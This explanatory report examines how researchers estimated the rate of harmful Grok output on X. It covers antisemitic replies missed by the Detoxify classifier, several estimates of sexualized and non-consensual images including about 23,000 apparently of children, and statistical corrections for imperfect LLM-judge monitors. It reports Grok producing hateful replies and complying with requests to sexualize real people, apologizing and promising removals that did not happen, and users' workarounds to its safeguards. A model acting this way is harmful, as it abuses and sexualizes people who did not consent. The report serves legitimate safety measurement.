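Even if Grok had posted 200 antisemitic replies, enough to cause a worldwide scandal, the sample would probably have contained none of them. The reduced quota made this more likely, but with the usual 300 conversations per block, the chance of missing all 200 would still have been about 45%.

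If there were 2,000 such replies, a small sample is a poor explanation for finding none. Counting all the Grok replies in each thread would roughly double the expected numbers, which makes that explanation even weaker. It would less than double the information, because replies in the same thread tend to resemble each other.

Searching minute by minute would have been more likely to catch any of the antisemitic replies. At the rate Bobek and colleagues collected posts, a 16-hour search would yield about 3,600 posts before exclusions, and the chance of missing all 200 replies would be under 3%. But their collection had ended in May, before the replies were posted.

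#### Hatred without slurs

Detoxify may also have missed antisemitic replies in the sample. When users asked Grok about its remark "every damn time" on the woman's surname, it replied that it was alluding to a meme about people with names that are "often Jewish". The phrase contains no slur and only a mild swear word, so a reader has to know the meme and see the surname to understand the attack. *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (PinkNews, 2025) quotes another reply that recommended Hitler as the right person to deal with supposed anti-white hatred, also without using a slur.

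Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that standard classifiers struggle with context, including sarcasm, and they used Google's Gemini to judge trolling and arguments in the threads. However, they relied on Detoxify to find toxic replies, and their annotators read only the replies it flagged. The annotators would not have seen an antisemitic reply that scored below the threshold.

*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration on X, used language models instead of Detoxify to rate toxicity from 1 to 5, and reported a reasonably strong correlation with human ratings. A language model is more likely than Detoxify to recognize the meme, but it would also need the surrounding thread as input.

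The order in which the software assigned labels could also have contributed. It checked for obscenity before identity attacks and stopped at the first category whose threshold the reply met. The threshold for obscenity was also lower, at 0.6 instead of 0.9. A racist reply with enough swearing would therefore be labeled obscene. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the annotators read all 150 obscene replies, and the paper describes severe violations as virtually nonexistent.

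#### How the explanations combine

These explanations reinforce each other. Suppose that one in 100 replies was antisemitic during the episode, that half of those were gone before collection, and that Detoxify recognized one in ten of the rest. Together, the missing replies and the missed detections would cut the expected number of flagged replies from four to 0.2 and raise the chance of seeing none from 2% to about 82%. Even if one reply in 20 was antisemitic, the chance of seeing none would be 37% under the same assumptions. The zero is therefore very weak evidence about how Grok behaved on July 8.

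The classifier's part in this would be the easiest to test, because news organizations quoted many of the deleted replies and anyone can run Detoxify on them. If Detoxify gives them low scores, a larger sample alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

### How a fringe rate can also be a lower bound

Migliarini and colleagues call safety failures "a fringe phenomenon" but also say their rate should be treated as "a conservative lower bound". These statements are compatible because more than 99.9% of the replies they found passed the classifier, but X may have removed others before they could find them. If the true failure rate were five times higher, it would still be under half a percent.

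However, calling 0.09% a lower bound is too strong. Missing deleted posts and coded hatred makes the estimate too low, but counting harmless swearing and focusing on busy threads make it too high. Nobody has measured these errors, so the true share of abusive replies could be above or below 0.09%. The case for a lower bound is much better for severe abuse, such as threats and racism, because moderators have more reason to delete it and the study found none.

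At the average volume Mei and colleagues measured, 0.09% of replies would be about 280 a day. Most would have a tiny audience, but that audience may well include the person Grok is insulting, since the reply appears in a thread they are reading.

The seven-month average is also a poor guide to the rate on any particular day. To detect an episode, researchers should report rates by day or hour and collect replies soon after Grok posts them. Mei and colleagues' method would have captured replies before moderators reacted, but it would have collected only about 350 in those 16 hours, too few to reliably detect a problem affecting one reply in 1,000.

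### Other evidence on hateful replies

No other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated the rate of hateful or insulting text replies from a broad sample. Bobek and colleagues classified users' prompts as harassment but didn't score Grok's answers for abuse. Mei and colleagues deliberately focused on everyday uses. Nearly 8% of the exchanges they studied included criticism of Grok, so their data would help show how often it responds in kind.

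In March 2026, when users were asking Grok for "vulgar" comments, a Sky News analysis of its public replies found racist, profane posts about Islam and Hinduism. X reportedly opened an investigation in response (Reuters, *X probes offensive posts by xAI’s Grok chatbot, Sky News reports*, 2026). The posts are good evidence that Grok would still produce religious hatred on request eight months after the July episode, but they don't show how often it did so.

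The Anti-Defamation League, a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism, tested several chatbots with chosen prompts containing antisemitic and extremist material and scored their responses. Grok ranked last and Anthropic's Claude ranked first with a score of 80, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*. The scores are useful for comparing chatbots but, as with Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews, they can't be converted into a rate for everyday use.

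The 2.04 million conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected in February and March 2026 may allow a better estimate. They cover the weeks when users were asking for vulgar comments, but the researchers searched them only for sexualized images. The researchers collected about 55,000 conversations a day, roughly 90 times as many as Migliarini and colleagues' July quota allowed. At that rate, a 16-hour episode in which one reply in 10,000 was abusive would leave three or four examples in the sample, if the researchers collected them before X removed them.

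## How many sexualized images did Grok post, and why do the estimates differ?

Grok posted about 1.8 million or about 3 million sexualized images on X in roughly ten days around New Year 2026, according to the two best-documented estimates. Other figures from the same weeks range from one image a minute to 6,700 an hour. Most of these figures could be right, because the researchers counted different kinds of images on different days.

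### From the editing feature to the restrictions

The trend seems to have begun with adult-content creators who had Grok sexualize pictures of themselves as advertising, according to *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025), a post by Copyleaks, which sells AI-detection software. Other users almost immediately made the same requests about women who hadn't consented.

In late December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit images on the platform with one click. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), a report by the British nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate, states that the feature's popularity surged on December 29. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), puts the turning point at December 31, when Musk posted a Grok-made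 picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

X restricted image generation through the Grok account to paying users on January 9, though the Times article gives the date as January 8. On January 14, X announced that it had also stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and DW reported that this applied to paying users too. Neither restriction applied to Grok's own website and app, which the estimates also leave out.

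### Five estimates in one unit

Copyleaks made the earliest estimate, on December 31. Its staff briefly browsed the public photo tab of Grok's account and looked for sexualized images that seemed to show real women and gave no clear sign of their consent. They found roughly one a minute "in the observed image stream".

Two days later, Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted between December 25 and January 1, without filtering them by content. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, classified 53% of the images as showing someone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar results, but its margin of error was about ten percentage points, so it could only rule out large mistakes. Bouchaud didn't claim that the sample represented everything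 Grok posted, and gave no total.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced a total of 3,002,712 sexualized images between December 29 and January 8. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the about 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period, and an AI tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualized. The center then applied that share to all 4.6 million. It counted photorealistic images as sexualized if they showed a person in a sexual position, angle or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids.

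Conger and colleagues used a larger sample and counted only sexualized images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to January 7, one to find images containing women and one to judge whether the images were sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's images most likely contained sexualized imagery of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted between December 31 and January 8. They described this as a conservative estimate.

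Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, analyzed the images Grok posted over 24 hours on January 5 and 6. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports that Grok posted about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour. Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized. The article doesn't explain how she collected or labeled them.

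The table converts these figures to images per hour.

| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Share of Grok's images | All Grok images per hour | Counted images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | Part of December 31 | Sexualized images of apparently real women, with no clear sign of consent | Not given | Not given | 60, in the stream observed |
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% | About 1,400 | About 760 |
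| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualized images of women | 41% | 20,400 | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Photorealistic sexualized images of anyone | 65% | 17,500 | 11,400 |
| Oh | 24 hours, January 5 to 6 | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% | About 7,900 | 6,700 |

Two rows needed an extra assumption. Bouchaud gave no total, so the table uses the Times count for December 22 to 30, which covers most of the same days. Oh's total comes from dividing 6,700 by 85%, which assumes both figures describe the same images.

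### Explaining the gaps

The Times and the center agree closely on how many images Grok posted, with totals that differ by about 0.2 million. The center's period includes two extra days, December 29 and 30, which could plausibly explain the difference, since the Times counted 311,762 images for the nine days ending on December 30. The Times took its counts from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X.

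The disagreement is about what share of the images were sexualized. The hourly rates understate it because the center's period includes two extra days before the main surge, which lower its average. If 65% of the 4.4 million images in the Times period were sexualized, the rate would be about 13,200 an hour, compared with the Times estimate of 8,300.

Leaving out men probably accounts for about half of this gap. In Bouchaud's sample, women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire. If the same was true of the center's sexualized images, about 53% of all its images would be sexualized images of women, 12 points below its published figure and 12 points above the Times figure. The rest could come from swimwear, which the center counted automatically. The Times article links to OpenAI's moderation tool, which is designed to detect sexual content, so the second model the Times used may not have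 counted many ordinary pictures of people in swimsuits. The reporters were also trying not to overcount.

Oh's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Oh found the highest share of sexualized images but fewer of them per hour than either the Times or the center, so Oh must have counted far fewer images overall. Oh's collection may have missed many images, as searches of X often do. January 5 and 6 may also have been quiet days, although X's head of product wrote on January 6 that four days of that month had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, which makes a very quiet day less likely.

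An analysis by the company Peryton Intelligence has a similar problem, because its peak is about the same as the Times estimate for an average day. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*, an excerpt from The Guardian, reports that the trend peaked on January 2 with 199,612 requests. The Times estimated an average of 200,000 sexualized images of women a day. A peak should be well above the average, so Peryton probably counted a narrower set of requests or missed some.

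Copyleaks' figure is so low mostly because it wasn't an estimate for the whole of X. Its staff scrolled through a photo tab, which shows only some of the images, and rejected any in which the woman might have consented or might not be real. Even before the surge, Grok was posting about 24 images a minute on average. One qualifying image a minute would be about 4% of those, far below Bouchaud's 53%, so the staff probably saw only a small part of the stream and also applied much stricter criteria.

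Bouchaud's hourly figure is low for a different reason. Most of the days in the sample came before Grok's output multiplied, though the share of images that were sexualized is similar to the other estimates. At New Year, the number of images grew far more than the share that were sexualized, so percentages alone don't reflect most of what happened.

Some of the confusion comes from later reports. Oh's original figure was 6,700 images an hour, or about 160,000 over 24 hours, but Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported it as about 6,700 in 24 hours. Oh also compared Grok with the five other leading websites for such images, which averaged 79 an hour. TechSpot took that as their combined output, though the Bloomberg article could also mean 79 each.

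### Sexualized, minimally dressed and non-consensual images

These labels overlap, but they cover different sets of images. If a woman posts her own beach photo and asks Grok to change the background, the result shows minimal attire and meets the center's definition of sexualized, but she has consented to it. A photorealistic picture of an invented person in underwear also meets both definitions, but it shows no real person who could consent. An image of a fully clothed person in a sexual pose would meet the center's definition but not Bouchaud's.

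An image can also be non-consensual without being sexualized. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief that followed Bouchaud's report, gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. Neither the center's definition nor Bouchaud's would necessarily include it, even though the woman might consider it a serious violation.

The center acknowledged that it couldn't separate edited photographs from images made from text alone, because it didn't collect the users' prompts or the original pictures. It also couldn't tell whether an original was already sexualized or whether the person in it had agreed to the edit. The OECD entry nevertheless describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. AI Forensics made a similar unsupported claim about its own work when its policy brief called Bouchaud's report an analysis of "non-consensual sexualized images", although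 Bouchaud had measured clothing rather than consent.

Many of the images were probably non-consensual. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, and found that 97.5% of the replies calling on Grok were to somebody else's post. That figure includes replies from people who only wanted a fact checked, so it doesn't measure consent. Women told Bloomberg that they had found altered pictures of themselves and had been unable to get X to remove them. Even if only a tenth of the center's 3 million images were edited pictures of people who hadn't consented, that would be 300,000 in eleven days.

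### The estimate of 23,000 images of children

In its sample, the center found 101 sexualized images that appeared to depict children. Each sampled image represents about 231 of the 4.6 million images, which gives the published estimate of 23,338 such images.

Another random sample of 20,000 would probably have contained a slightly different number. For a rare outcome like this, the standard deviation of the count is close to the square root of the count, or about ten. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard deviations either way, from roughly 81 to 121 images. Multiplying by 231 gives about 19,000 to 28,000 images across X.

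The same calculation for all sexualized images gives a proportionally much narrower interval, from 2.97 million to 3.03 million, because the sample contained nearly 13,000 of them. That precision is misleading because the interval does not account for errors by the AI tool that labeled the images.

The center reports that the tool had an F1 score of 95%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that were sexualized) and recall (the share of sexualized images that were flagged), so it doesn't show whether false alarms or misses were more common. If all the tool's mistakes were false alarms, its precision would be about 90% and the true total about 2.7 million. If they were all misses, its recall would be about 90% and the true total about 3.3 million. Labeling errors could therefore shift the estimate roughly ten times as much as random sampling error could.

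To count the images of children, the center used an AI-assisted process and then had people confirm that the person shown was clearly under 18. Manual review removes false alarms, but it can't recover images the AI missed. Counting only people who are clearly under 18 also excludes many older teenagers. Both would make the estimate of 23,338 too low. But reviewers may have mistaken some young adults for children, since age is especially hard to judge in an artificial image, and that would make the estimate too high.

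The estimates depend heavily on the method. Among 20,000 images, Bouchaud found 30 of young people in minimal attire, less than a third of the center's count from a sample of the same size. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. Bouchaud looked only for minimal attire, reviewed only the images in which Gemini had judged someone to be 18 or younger, and used images mostly from before the surge. Some posts may also have disappeared before the collection on January 2.

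The center's estimate could have been even lower if it had begun sampling later, after more posts were deleted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that only 29% of the sexualized images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on January 15. If the same share of all such images remained, a random sample begun that day would have led to an estimate of fewer than 7,000. The center also found that some images remained available at their direct web addresses after the posts were deleted.

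People have since repeated the estimate as if it were more certain. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), an opinion article on the EU's handling of the case, says users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is the middle of a range that starts at about 19,000. Child sexual abuse material is also a legal category, and some of the images may fall outside it because the center's definition of "sexualized" includes swimwear. The center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, encouraged people to see the images as abuse material by calling Grok "a factory for the production of sexual abuse material", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

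Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. His statement doesn't contradict the center's estimate, because an image could meet the center's definition without showing nudity.

### What changed after the restrictions

AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. The paywall alone probably didn't cause this. It must have cut the number of images, because verified users had made 22% of them before January 9 and made virtually all of them afterward. But it would have changed the share in minimal attire only if paying users asked for different pictures from everyone else. AI Forensics concluded that X had added some safeguards, which fits X's January 14 announcement that such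 measures were already in place.

The fall may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Conger and colleagues found that Grok had largely stopped putting women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. If Gemini didn't classify those as minimal attire, the count would have missed some unwanted edits that were still being made.

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology began collecting Grok's public conversations about five weeks after the second restriction. They give the most careful account of how users and Grok produced each image, because they examined the request and the original picture as well as the result.

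The researchers used ten accounts to make up to about 3,000 requests a day in total. Each request returned about twenty conversations however busy Grok was, so the sample of 2.04 million conversations slightly underrepresents busy periods. It is still much closer to a random sample than one collected by searching for particular words.

Grok generated an image in 51,477 of the conversations. The researchers could no longer retrieve the pictures for 1,436 of them, which left 50,041. They then used Qwen3.5 to classify whether the user had explicitly asked for NSII and whether Grok had complied, partly by comparing the original picture with the new one. They had only one annotator check the conversations it flagged, to limit how many people had to look at the material.

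In 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented. The low end of the reported range, 2.94%, excludes these cases and the high end, 3.05%, includes them, so the range is not a confidence interval. In the other 1,469 cases, users referred to the person as someone else, which suggests that the person didn't consent but doesn't prove it.

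The same cases make up about 0.07% of all 2.04 million conversations, and the 839 users responsible were 4.2% of the 19,998 who asked for an image. The study can't measure what share of NSII requests Grok granted, because the researchers kept only conversations in which it generated an image. Requests that Grok refused outright count only in the 2.04 million total.

Sampling error alone puts the 3.05% estimate between about 2.9% and 3.2%, assuming the conversations are independent. Other uncertainties are larger. If all 1,436 missing pictures were NSII, the share would be about 5.8%. That is an extreme assumption, but users and moderators probably had more reason to delete NSII than other images. The number of cases Qwen3.5 missed is also uncertain, because the researchers checked only 100 of the conversations it had not flagged.

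Human judgment adds some uncertainty too. Three of the researchers independently labeled 200 conversations. Their agreement on whether Grok had complied was 0.736 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed about whether some images showed a real person and whether some edits were intimate. A different annotator might therefore have confirmed noticeably more or fewer than 1,526 cases.

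#### Daily pattern and repeat users

The cases continued throughout the five weeks. On most days the share of image conversations containing NSII was in the low single digits, but on several days it was above 4%, and it peaked at just over 6%. The collection averaged about 1,400 image conversations a day, so chance would usually keep the daily share between about 2% and 4%. The peak therefore probably reflects a real change in what people were asking for, which one or two very active users could have caused.

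Of the 839 users responsible, 669 had one confirmed case each. The other 170 accounted for 857 cases, or 56.2%. Grok fulfilled 309 requests from the nine most active accounts, an average of about 34 each. Fontana and colleagues give this as 20.3% of the total.

Banning those nine accounts would have left most of the problem. Without their cases, about 2.4% of image conversations would still have contained NSII. The sample also includes only some of Grok's conversations, so a user with one case in it may have made many similar requests that the researchers never saw.

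The model labeled 80.9% of the people in the pictures as feminine-presenting, and it agreed with human annotators on this almost every time. There was one target in 85.9% of cases. The model classed 22.7% of the targets as private individuals, but that figure is much less reliable because the model matched the annotators on people's public roles only 52% of the time.

#### Comparing January with March

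The center found 65% in its sample by counting every photorealistic person in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues found 3% in the Delft sample by counting only images that fulfilled an explicit request for NSII. Because the two counts used different criteria, the difference between them doesn't measure how well the restrictions worked. Fontana and colleagues also had no data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether NSII became more or less common.

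The number of images of all kinds almost certainly fell. In late December, at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok asked it for an image, according to Bouchaud. In the Delft collection, Grok generated an image in only 2.5% of conversations. The difference between requests and completed images can't easily account for a tenfold gap.

Fontana and colleagues don't give an hourly rate for NSII, but their figures are enough for a rough estimate. They found 1,526 cases in 37 days, so the rate was at least 1.7 an hour. If Grok was still posting about 13,000 replies an hour, as Mei and colleagues measured in late 2025, the Delft share implies about ten cases an hour, or 240 a day. That would be a tiny fraction of the January rates, even allowing for the narrower definition, but it would mean Grok was still sexualizing pictures of people every few minutes two months after X announced that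 it had stopped this.

### Collections made only of abusive requests

*Grok'd*, an analysis by the nonprofit research group CIR, covers one hour of X on January 7. It reports 1,625 requests for Grok to generate abusive imagery, 1,168 about women and 457 about men. Of the requests about women, 98% were sexualized.

CIR's 98% can't be compared with the center's 65% or the Times's 41%. CIR had limited access to X's data, so it found the requests by searching for themes and keywords, and it acknowledges that this introduced selection bias. A request for a picture of a bridge, for example, would not have been collected, so the data can't show what share of all requests to Grok were abusive. Different keywords could also have changed the 98%.

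CIR's hourly count of 1,625 is at best a minimum number of abusive requests for that hour, so it isn't an estimate of the total either. The search could easily have missed requests that used unexpected words or other languages, and CIR counted what users asked for, whether or not Grok complied. The count is as compatible with 20,000 images an hour as with the 6,700 that Oh found a day or two earlier.

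CIR's collection is more useful for studying how people made the requests. More than half of the requests contained similar or repeated language, including dozens of nearly identical prompts that users had apparently copied from each other. This suggests a simple filter on common phrases could have stopped many of them. CIR would also have needed to collect harmless requests to check how often such a filter would block them by mistake.

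### Replies from X and xAI

Neither X nor xAI gave its own count. They didn't respond to the Times, and X didn't respond to Bloomberg. When AFP asked xAI about the center's findings, xAI sent an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies".

In early January, the Grok account posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). Like Grok's explanation of its posts about Musk, this is poor evidence of what had gone wrong. The Star reports that Grok often apologized to women and promised to remove images that then stayed online.

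Musk and X have mostly blamed users. Musk wrote in January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In November, after Oregon and Virginia sued over the images, X said that people had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The statement was about sexual material involving minors and the image generator Grok Imagine.

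AI Forensics found that users hadn't needed to get around Grok's restrictions, because Grok had complied with simple, direct requests. Circumvention is therefore a poor explanation for the millions of images that Grok had posted by January 9. Some users did look for workarounds, and that day CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two that people were using to make child sexual abuse material.

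## How are rare abusive outputs counted when the classifier makes mistakes?

To count rare abuse, researchers usually have a classifier label every output, then have people check a sample of the labels to estimate how often the classifier is wrong. The hardest part is checking the outputs labeled harmless, because there are so many that one missed case in a small sample can represent hundreds in the full collection. In the Delft study of Grok's images, a single missed case would raise the estimated prevalence from 3% to 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 8%.

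### Reading a random sample

The simplest method is to have people, rather than a classifier, read a random sample of outputs and count the abusive ones. If they find none, the rule of three puts the upper 95% bound on the prevalence at three divided by the sample size.

If the true prevalence is p, the chance that n random outputs include no abuse is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n and is lower at any higher prevalence, so a sample with no abuse gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. For 100,000 outputs, the bound is about 0.003%, which would still allow up to 30,000 abusive replies a month from a chatbot that sends a billion.

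Estimating a rate requires reading more outputs than ruling one out. To get within about 20% of the true rate, researchers need to find roughly 96 abusive outputs. At a prevalence of 0.1%, they would have to read about 96,000 outputs, which would take 800 hours at 30 seconds each.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of a classifier. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the LLM judges that MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses to find faults in its products' replies. After some adjustments, each judge caught every example in a set of severe failures prepared for it. But the smallest set had only 12 examples, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a recall as low as 73.5%. The examples were also synthetic and deliberately unambiguous, so recall on subtler failures could be lower.

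The rule of three assumes that the classifier catches every abusive output. If a classifier with a recall of 20% flags nothing in 100,000 outputs, the upper bound is 0.015%, five times the 0.003% for a classifier with perfect recall. If the recall is unknown, the count gives no upper bound. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 study of LLM judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, makes this point about a judge that reported a defect rate of zero. Detoxify's count of zero identity attacks among Grok's replies has the same weakness.

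### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that a chatbot sends a million replies, of which 0.1% are abusive. A classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. On average, it will sort them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| **Total** | **10,940** | **989,060** | **1,000,000** |

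The classifier flags about 1.09% of the replies, 11 times the true prevalence of abuse, and only about 9% of its flags are correct. Harmless replies outnumber abusive ones by 999 to one, so wrongly flagging just 1% of them produces about ten false flags for every abusive reply. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly the same as the prevalence.

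The share of outputs flagged as abusive is too high when abuse is rare and too low when it is common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that false alarms and misses cancel out when the prevalence equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. For this classifier, that is 1% ÷ (1% + 5%), or about 17%. The prevalence of abuse by a mainstream chatbot is nearly always far below 17%, so the flagged share is nearly always too high.

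Before MagicSchool's team adjusted its judges, their precision was even lower than the hypothetical classifier's: only 24 of 4,002 flags (0.6%) were real failures. The team softened the judges' instructions, chose a suitable model for each judge, and ran many of them several times on the same reply, counting a failure only if every run agreed. Precision rose to 49% (43 of 88 flags).

This is a sensible way to choose which replies staff should read, but it doesn't measure prevalence, because nobody knows how many real failures the stricter judges miss. The raw rates could also change for reasons unrelated to the product. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one judge, the share of replies that passed its test of factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Rohlfs and colleagues found that only the measurement had changed.

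### Correcting the flagged share

If researchers know how often a classifier errs, they can work backward from the flagged share to the true prevalence. Flags come from abusive outputs that the classifier catches and from harmless ones that it gets wrong:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

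prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Medical texts usually write the correction in terms of sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity (100% minus the false-positive rate). In the example, the correction gives (1.094% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

It is exactly right because the example assumes that the researchers know the error rates. In practice they estimate them from outputs that people have labeled, and when abuse is rare, a tiny error in the false-positive rate has a huge effect:

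| Estimated false-positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.05% | 0.05% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

Even if people labeled 38,000 harmless replies, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate would run from about 0.9% to 1.1%, which covers every false-positive rate in the table. Recall hardly matters by comparison. If it were 85% instead of 95%, the corrected prevalence would rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

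Advice written for ordinary AI benchmarks can mislead people who are counting abuse. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labeled answers are enough to give an interval less than ten percentage points wide. That is useful when a model gets a third of its answers right, but it is far too wide to measure a prevalence of 0.1%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, a 2026 paper on this kind of rare event, recommends sizing the validation sample mainly by how many harmless items it needs.

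A negative estimate means that the classifier flagged fewer outputs than its estimated false-positive rate alone would produce. In a medical example on RDocumentation, a site that hosts manuals for the statistical language R, six of 151 young children tested positive for a stomach bacterium. The test's false-positive rate was 7.3%, so about 11 positives would be expected even if no children were infected. The corrected prevalence is −4%, with an interval from −6% to 1%. Infection was probably rare in that group.

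Very small validation samples often produce corrected rates below zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a 2026 study of AI recommendation systems, an LLM judge's specificity on a film catalog was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of their assignments, does this by restricting its corrected rates to between 0 and 1. Replacing negative estimates with zero avoids impossible rates, but it makes the estimates too high on average because it raises some that are too low without lowering any that are too high. *ScopeBench* uses the corrected rates only as a check on its main results, which is reasonable.

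The correction also fails when a classifier can barely distinguish abusive outputs from harmless ones. The formula divides by the difference between the recall and the false-positive rate, which is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of this difference. If the difference falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the variance becomes nine times as large.

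### Reading more of the suspicious outputs

It is more efficient to have people read a larger share of the outputs that are likely to be abusive, then adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose a classifier divides a million replies into two groups, called strata, with 50,000 suspicious replies in one and 950,000 ordinary replies in the other. People read 5,000 random replies from each.

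| Stratum | Replies | Read | Abusive replies found | Weight of each | Estimated abusive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 50,000 | 5,000 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Ordinary | 950,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 190 | 190 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **10,000** | **91** | | **1,090** |

Suspicious replies had a one in ten chance of selection and ordinary replies one in 190, so each abusive reply found among the suspicious ones counts as ten, and the single one found among the ordinary ones counts as 190. With these weights, the estimated prevalence is 0.109%. Dividing the 91 abusive replies found by the 10,000 sampled would give 0.91%, more than eight times the weighted estimate.

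This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which weights every selected item by the inverse of its chance of selection. It is correct on average because an abusive reply with a one in 190 chance of selection counts 190 times if selected and zero times otherwise, so it contributes one on average. The researchers need to know every reply's chance of selection, and no chance can be zero. Weights can't compensate for posts that X deleted before anyone could sample them.

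A classifier that sorts replies badly makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because researchers sample replies at random within each stratum. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, a 2026 paper on checking AI outputs, makes the same argument about strata based on a model's stated confidence.

In the example, the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about 0.021 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 25,000 replies to be as precise. The single abusive reply in the ordinary stratum accounts for about a sixth of the estimate but four-fifths of its variance. Another random sample could easily have contained none or three such replies.

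The gain from this approach depends on how well the classifier's scores identify the cases of interest. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divided items into strata and gave suspicious items within each stratum a higher chance of selection. They tested this method by estimating the error rates of various classifiers. For a handwritten-digit classifier with a 1% error rate, the mean squared error with 100 labels was about a ninth of that from random sampling. On a small breast cancer data set, the scores were a poor guide to errors, and selecting items by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling. Adding strata made it better than random sampling.

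### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a newer correction that combines the classifier's labels for every reply with human labels for a random sample. In the earlier example of a million replies, the classifier flagged 1.094%. If people label 20,000 random replies and find 20 abusive ones, while the classifier flags 219 of the same replies, the classifier has overcounted by 199, or 0.995% of the sample. Subtracting this from 1.094% gives an estimated prevalence of 0.099%. The method doesn't require separate estimates of the classifier's recall or false-positive rate.

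A refinement called PPI++ starts instead from the share of outputs that humans labeled abusive in the sample. It adjusts that share by a fraction of the difference between the classifier's flagged share in the whole collection and in the human-labeled sample, using the fraction that minimizes the estimate's variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, even the basic version has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

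However, this advantage is small when abuse is rare. The table applies the standard variance formulas to the same million replies, with 20,000 human labels for each method and a true prevalence of 0.1%. The comparison is illustrative and doesn't come from any of these papers.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Count the human labels and ignore the classifier | 0.022 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.076 |
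| Basic prediction-powered inference | 0.071 |
| PPI++ | 0.021 |
| Label all 10,940 flagged replies and a random 9,060 of the others | 0.007 |

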